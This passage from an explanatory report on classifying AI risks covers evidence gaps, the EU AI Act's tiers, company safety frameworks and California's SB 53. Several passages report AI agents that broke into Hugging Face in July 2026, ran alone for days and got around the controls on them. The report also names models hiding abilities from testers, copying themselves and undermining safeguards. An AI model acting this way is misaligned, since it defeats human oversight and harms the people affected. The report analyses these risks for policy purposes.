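That study answers three of the four questions for one program by explaining the mechanism, finding the harm in real hospitals and measuring it. The worst case is also limited, since the program can only harm people whose care it affects. Bias is unusually easy to measure because an auditor can run the same program on records from different groups and compare the results. But most programs never get such an audit, and general-purpose chatbots also have no fixed list of decisions to check.

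Privacy researchers have had similar success with particular systems. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got an early language model to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including people's names and phone numbers. Legal decisions provide further evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. No similar record exists for manipulation or loss of critical thinking.

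Newer privacy risks are less well understood. People tell AI companions things they would not tell a friend, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of this they keep or how they use it. A data breach can expose only the people in the database, but a government could use AI to watch an entire population, with no comparable limit on the harm.

### Low risk or poor measurement?

When there is little evidence of a harm, the risk may be low, or people may not have looked properly. One way to tell is to ask whether the harm would have left evidence if it had happened.

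Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some harm is widespread, and nobody has found any sign of it. If a widespread harm would have been noticed 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If it would have been noticed only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%, so the lack of evidence should barely change your estimate.

A large biological attack would be hard to miss, so we can be fairly confident that nobody has carried one out with AI's help. This is less reassuring about the future, because future models will be more capable. A slow loss of critical thinking would be very hard to detect, because hardly anyone measured how well people reasoned before chatbots arrived.

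Misbehaving AI agents were closer to the second case than most people had assumed. Before July 2026, no break-outs had been reported, which seemed mildly reassuring. The companies already had the evidence in their records, but they found it only after the attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to search. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour in May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

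Better measurement can also make a stable risk look as if it is growing, as may be happening with the OECD's records. Most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich countries and from people who use AI in English, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so some of the worst problems may be in the places with the least evidence.

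### The evidence dilemma

Governments must decide whether to act on AI risks before the evidence is in, a choice Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to repeal, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The dilemma is sharper for AI than for many technologies because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, the UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and several generations of AI models may come out before then.

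The idea is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology is slow and expensive because so many people and businesses depend on it. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 1900, for example, a city could have planned around trams instead of cars at little cost, but few people foresaw the traffic jams and smog that cars would cause. By the time everyone knew about these problems, suburbs that depended on cars had already been built.

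Collingridge was mainly concerned that technology becomes harder to control, while Bengio and colleagues also stress that early rules can be mistakes. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies to both problems. A government can repeal a rule that requires companies to report incidents, but nobody can recall an AI model once people around the world have downloaded it. This is a reason for more caution about releasing a model for download than about requiring incident reports, though rules can also become entrenched once companies and officials have built their work around them.

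When the panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel made no such recommendation because its mandate is to describe the evidence, not to recommend policies. Whether waiting is sensible depends partly on what governments would learn from it. A government that waits two years to see how AI affects employment will have better statistics, but some people will have lost their jobs in the meantime. If it waits for proof that AI can help a terrorist start a pandemic, it might not get that proof until a pandemic has started.

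Qiao and colleagues suggest choosing a response by how urgent a risk is and how bad its consequences could be, which does not require knowing its probability. Fraud needs a quick reaction, gradual changes in employment need long-term monitoring, and severe, irreversible harms need checks before release. This seems sensible, but they set no thresholds for urgency or severity, so two governments could classify the same risk differently.

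Governments can also make the missing evidence available sooner by getting independent researchers access to companies' records of how people use AI and how it behaves in tests. Those records already contain much of that evidence. Giving researchers access would cost far less than most other precautions, but it would create privacy risks.

### Well understood does not mean safe

Voice-cloning fraud is well understood, but it continues because it is cheap to commit and the criminals are hard to catch. Similarly, road accidents are among the best understood risks in the world but still kill more than a million people a year. Insurers can predict next year's number quite accurately, and engineers know how to prevent many of them.

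Some well-understood AI risks, such as models making things up, persist because nobody has a complete solution. Others persist because the people who could fix them are not harmed by them. For example, a hospital might keep using a biased program because replacing it costs money and the patients it overlooks never find out.

A poorly understood risk may turn out to be small. AI manipulation of elections, for example, could prove no more effective than ordinary advertising. But governments still have to allow for the possibility that the harm from such a risk is much larger than anything seen so far. With a well-understood risk, they can at least compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

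The table gives a short answer to each of the four questions as of early December 2026.

| Risk | Is the mechanism known? | Has it happened outside the laboratory? | Has anyone measured how often? | Is there a limit on the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal content | Yes | Yes, many times | Partly, in a few surveys | Roughly, for money |
| Manipulation | Partly | Yes, but its effect is disputed | No | No |
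| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, and more often since September | Attacks yes, AI's share no | No |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly | No known attack | No attacks to count | No |
| Unreliable systems | Broadly, but not for individual errors | Yes | In tests, but rarely in use | Only if the system's powers are limited |
| Loss of control | Partly, and better since July | Only lesser incidents that people could stop | No | No |
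| Job losses | Partly | Probably, for some young workers | Employment yes, AI's share no | No |
| Loss of autonomy | Partly | Yes, for some skills | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes, where someone has audited the system | Roughly, for a single-purpose system |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Partly, from reported breaches | For one database, but not for mass surveillance |

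## What do laws and company safety frameworks do with these classes?

A hazard's class can determine whether a company may sell an AI system, what it must test first and whom it must tell if something goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies mostly assign the class based on things they can check in advance, such as what a system is for, how much computing power its developer used to train it, or how well it does on a test of dangerous skills. They rarely base it on a measured probability of harm.

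### The EU's four tiers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. According to the European Commission's summary of the law, *AI Act*, it sorts AI systems into four risk levels. The dates in the table are from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects amendments made in July 2026.

| Tier | Example | What the law requires | When |
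|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly as a result | Nobody may sell or use it | Since February 2025 for eight practices, and since 2 December 2026 for a ninth |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applications | Traceable decisions, human oversight, accuracy and security | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
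| Limited or transparency risk | A customer service chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No special duties | Does not apply |

Most AI belongs in the bottom two tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples such as computer games and personalised product suggestions.

Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national regulators were ready. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

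The rules that apply to a program depend on its release date as well as its tier. If a company starts selling a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling copies under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. If a competitor releases an equally risky program a month later, that program has to meet the new requirements from the start.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and the delay doesn't change them. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". They did narrow one class a little, by clarifying when AI counts as a safety component of a product. For example, software that detects a passenger standing in a lift's doorway has a safety function, but software that selects the floor where an empty lift waits does not. The second program could still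 count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

### Intended use instead of measured probability

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent check before sale. Or its use may be on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider judges whether its system is exempt and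 must document that judgement.

Lawmakers considered probability and severity when they wrote the list, but nobody recalculates them for each product. One hiring program might wrongly reject 1% of qualified applicants and another 20%, yet the law classes both as high-risk. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it is at least as risky as those already there. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*, a law firm's copy of the relevant text, lists the criteria. They include whether anyone can reverse the harm, which was also one of Klinke and Renn's criteria, and how likely the system is to do good.

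Critics object that equally dangerous products can end up in different tiers. Zanotti and colleagues cite an example from Prainsack and Forgó: a smartwatch may pose risks similar to those of a medical device but escape the high-risk class because its maker sells it as a lifestyle gadget. Prainsack and Forgó argued that this favours companies that can afford to challenge a high-risk classification in court.

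How a provider describes its product can also affect the tier. A chatbot sold for diagnosing illnesses will probably count as a high-risk medical device. The same chatbot sold as a general assistant may only have to tell users that it is AI, even if thousands of them ask it about doses. A disclaimer in the manual does not exempt the company from the stricter rules if its advertisements promise medical advice, because the advertisements count too.

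The best defence of the Act's approach is that companies and regulators need to know a product's class before anyone uses it. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety law. A toy maker knows which rules apply because it makes toys, and does not have to wait for injury data. A tier based on measured probability would require data from real use, and companies would have good reason to dispute unfavourable numbers. Some harms are also hard to quantify. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project description from a German research group, points out that the Act's definition of risk implies quantities, while the Act also protects fundamental rights, which are qualitative. The project proposes weighing those rights against companies' purposes and the cost of regulation.

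Estimates are needed at a later stage, because the provider of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests matching the strictness of safeguards to how severe and how uncertain each risk is. The tier would then determine who has to do an assessment, and the assessment would determine how much protection is enough. This seems sensible for a hiring program but works less well for a chatbot with many uses, because assigning a tier depends on knowing what the product is for.

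#### Checking the list against real incidents

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) compared the Act's classes with 3,791 incidents, which the OECD had collected mostly from news reports between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or came under other EU laws, such as data protection. About 10% involved AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission looked more closely at about 30%. Two thirds of these concerned banned practices or similar abuses, and one third the high-risk areas.

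These proportions are rough, because the summaries were often too short to classify an incident properly and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The check still showed that the existing bans did not cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission also found many cases of political disinformation that belonged to a high-risk area but did not clearly match any listed use. It decided to keep monitoring these, along with AI companions, which worried several of the people it consulted.

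The July amendments added a ninth ban, on AI that makes such sexual images. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system meant to produce them, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An ordinary image generator without adequate safeguards can therefore fall into the top tier, even if it was not built to make these images.

### Systemic risk from general-purpose models

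The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, because they have no single intended use. According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and these models by their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

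Under this law, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of its reach or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A scam that works just as well with a three-year-old model probably does not qualify, even if people lose a lot of money to it.

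This definition gives companies little idea of what to look for. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, therefore adds six characteristics that count towards calling a risk systemic, though a risk does not need all six. The table applies them to two hazards as an illustration.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A virus designed with AI's help | Gradual loss of critical thinking |
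|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The risk grows as models become more capable | Yes | Unclear, since a weak chatbot might be enough |
| Reach | The risk grows as more people use the model | Somewhat, though one user is enough | Yes |
| Speed | Harm can happen faster than people can respond | Yes | No |
| Cascading effects | One harm sets off others | Yes | Probably |
| Irreversibility | The harm is permanent or very hard to repair | Yes | Partly |
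| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can do enormous damage | Yes | No |

Sudden disasters meet more of the criteria on this list than slow ones, which can easily meet the criterion for reach but never those for speed or asymmetry. A company that wanted a short list of systemic risks could therefore leave out the gradual loss of critical thinking without obviously misreading the Code.

A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk it identifies, it estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the result with risk levels it set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model.

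The Code also requires the company to say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it (normally managing it day to day), supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but EU law presumes compliance only when a company follows official standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

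### How companies choose which hazards to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses five criteria to decide which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. A capability has to meet all five. The criteria may change because the company is rewriting the policy.

| Criterion | What it means | A hazard that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm | A disaster for which nobody can suggest a cause |
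| Measurable | Tests can show how close a model is to being dangerous | A model that hides its abilities during tests |
| Severe | The harm would reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | A faulty hiring program at one company |
| Net new | The same people could not have done it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021 | An ordinary phishing email |
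| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly repair it | A gradual loss of jobs that governments could offset |

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The "net new" criterion resembles the EU's condition that a systemic risk be specific to advanced models. Both focus on what new AI adds, which draws attention away from familiar harms that may be just as large.

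The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which it calls "critical capability levels". The company set these testing thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research, much as OpenAI did, but also for harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories and decided to deal with it mainly through rules for users. Both companies still have to assess manipulation for the European market because they signed the EU's Code.

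Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by using existing practices. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that.

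Most of the companies scored close to zero on identifying unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they would prevent "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without giving criteria for either term. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lead the whole industry to relax its standards, with each company using the others as justification.

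### Severe but not measurable

A hazard that could kill thousands but that nobody can test for fails one of OpenAI's five criteria. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could instead make it a "research category" and work on describing the danger and developing tests for it. These categories included a model's ability to work alone for long periods, copy itself without permission, hide abilities from testers and undermine safeguards. They had no "High" or "Critical" thresholds, so no test result would automatically trigger safeguards.

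Requiring measurement makes sense because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and a company that halted work over every danger it could imagine would never release anything. But it also means that companies make the weakest commitments about the hazards they understand least. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on their own for days and got around the controls on them, which is close to what two of the research categories describe. OpenAI did track hacking, so its main categories covered part of the danger.

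The other schemes treat such a hazard differently. Google DeepMind also set levels for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control, but called its approach to this problem exploratory. The EU's Code lists loss of control whether or not anyone can measure it well, and lets companies estimate the risk in words. Such an estimate might be little better than a guess, but the company at least has to make it, write it down and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

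### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have an annual revenue above $500 million. For catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, these companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess the risks, what safeguards they use and who makes the decisions, and then follow it;
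- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outsiders took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

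The law relies on publicity and on holding companies to their own promises. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company breaks the law if it promised to stop development at a certain threshold and carries on, but probably not if it only promised to "consider" stopping. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied already used such phrases for their most important decisions. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Publication may matter more than the fine, because customers, journalists and other governments can compare the promises and notice when a company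 weakens them.

### Sorting hazards by the response they need

Qiao and colleagues start with how to respond to a harm, rather than with the product or model, and choose the response based on the harm's urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether it is reversible. The examples in the table are illustrative.

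| Situation | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, but each incident is limited | Contain it quickly by sharing reports between platforms and warning people who may be affected | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Slow, with possibly widespread effects | Monitor it for years and adjust teaching, training and support for workers | Fewer jobs for beginners |
| Urgent, widespread and hard to reverse | Test for dangerous abilities before release, and keep the means to restrict or shut down the system | Help with making a biological weapon |
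| Less urgent, limited and easy to correct | Check quality routinely and listen to users | Small mistakes by a translation app |

The same hazard can need different responses in different places. If a hospital starts using the translation app to explain surgery to patients, mistakes become harder to correct and routine checks are no longer enough. Qiao and colleagues therefore want the classes reviewed regularly, as AI improves and people use it in new ways.

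The urgency scale combines factors that can conflict, such as frequency and the time available to act. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so the hazard scores low for frequency, but once a virus was spreading, there would be very little time to act. An official who cares most about frequency might assign the hazard to long-term monitoring, while one who cares most about time would want tests before release. Tests before release are surely the right choice for irreversible harms, because monitoring cannot undo a pandemic.

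### Estimated risk or precaution?

Rules based on estimated risk get stricter as harm becomes more likely or more severe. Precautionary rules restrict something before anyone knows how likely the harm is. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, contains a moderate version. It states that governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. A stronger version would forbid a technology until its makers showed it was safe.

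Most rules combine risk-based and precautionary approaches. The AI Act describes itself as risk-based, but it requires high-risk systems to meet its standards before they have hurt anyone. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm* attributes these advance controls to both precaution and proportionality.

Supporters of risk-based rules point out that precautions can do harm too. If a government bans a program that finds tumours because nobody knows how often it fails, some patients may die of tumours it would have found. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself, because doing nothing also carries a risk of serious harm and so the principle would forbid that too. Precaution alone doesn't show which dangers to take seriously. People can imagine far more disasters than they can guard against, so someone has to estimate, at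 least roughly, which ones are more probable.

The case for precaution is strongest when there is no good estimate of how likely a harm is. If a regulator has to show that a harm is likely before acting, the least understood hazards go unregulated, and a company has little reason to pay for research that might count against its product. If the company has to show that the product is safe enough, it gains from doing the research. Wrongly allowing a release may also be harder to undo than needlessly delaying one, since a government can end the delay but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

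The choice matters less when a precaution is cheap. In the earlier example, a $10 billion rule that halved the chance of a $1 trillion disaster was worth adopting if that chance exceeded 2%. If the rule cost only $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, and far fewer people would need to argue about the probability.

Making a precaution temporary also helps. Under EU food law, officials can restrict a food when scientists are unsure whether it is harmful, but they must review the restriction within a reasonable time. A similar rule for AI could require tests and limited release for a new kind of model, with the limits relaxed or tightened as evidence came in.

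That approach is harder to apply to superintelligence. Qiao and colleagues want developers to be cautious with work that could lead to it until they have established that it is safe and controllable, because science currently offers no rigorous guarantee of control. Researchers can study control in weaker systems, but the results may not hold for superintelligence, and they would have to build it to test it directly. A strict version of the rule might therefore never allow superintelligence to be built. People who think a mistake could be fatal to humanity may accept that, but those who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases may not.
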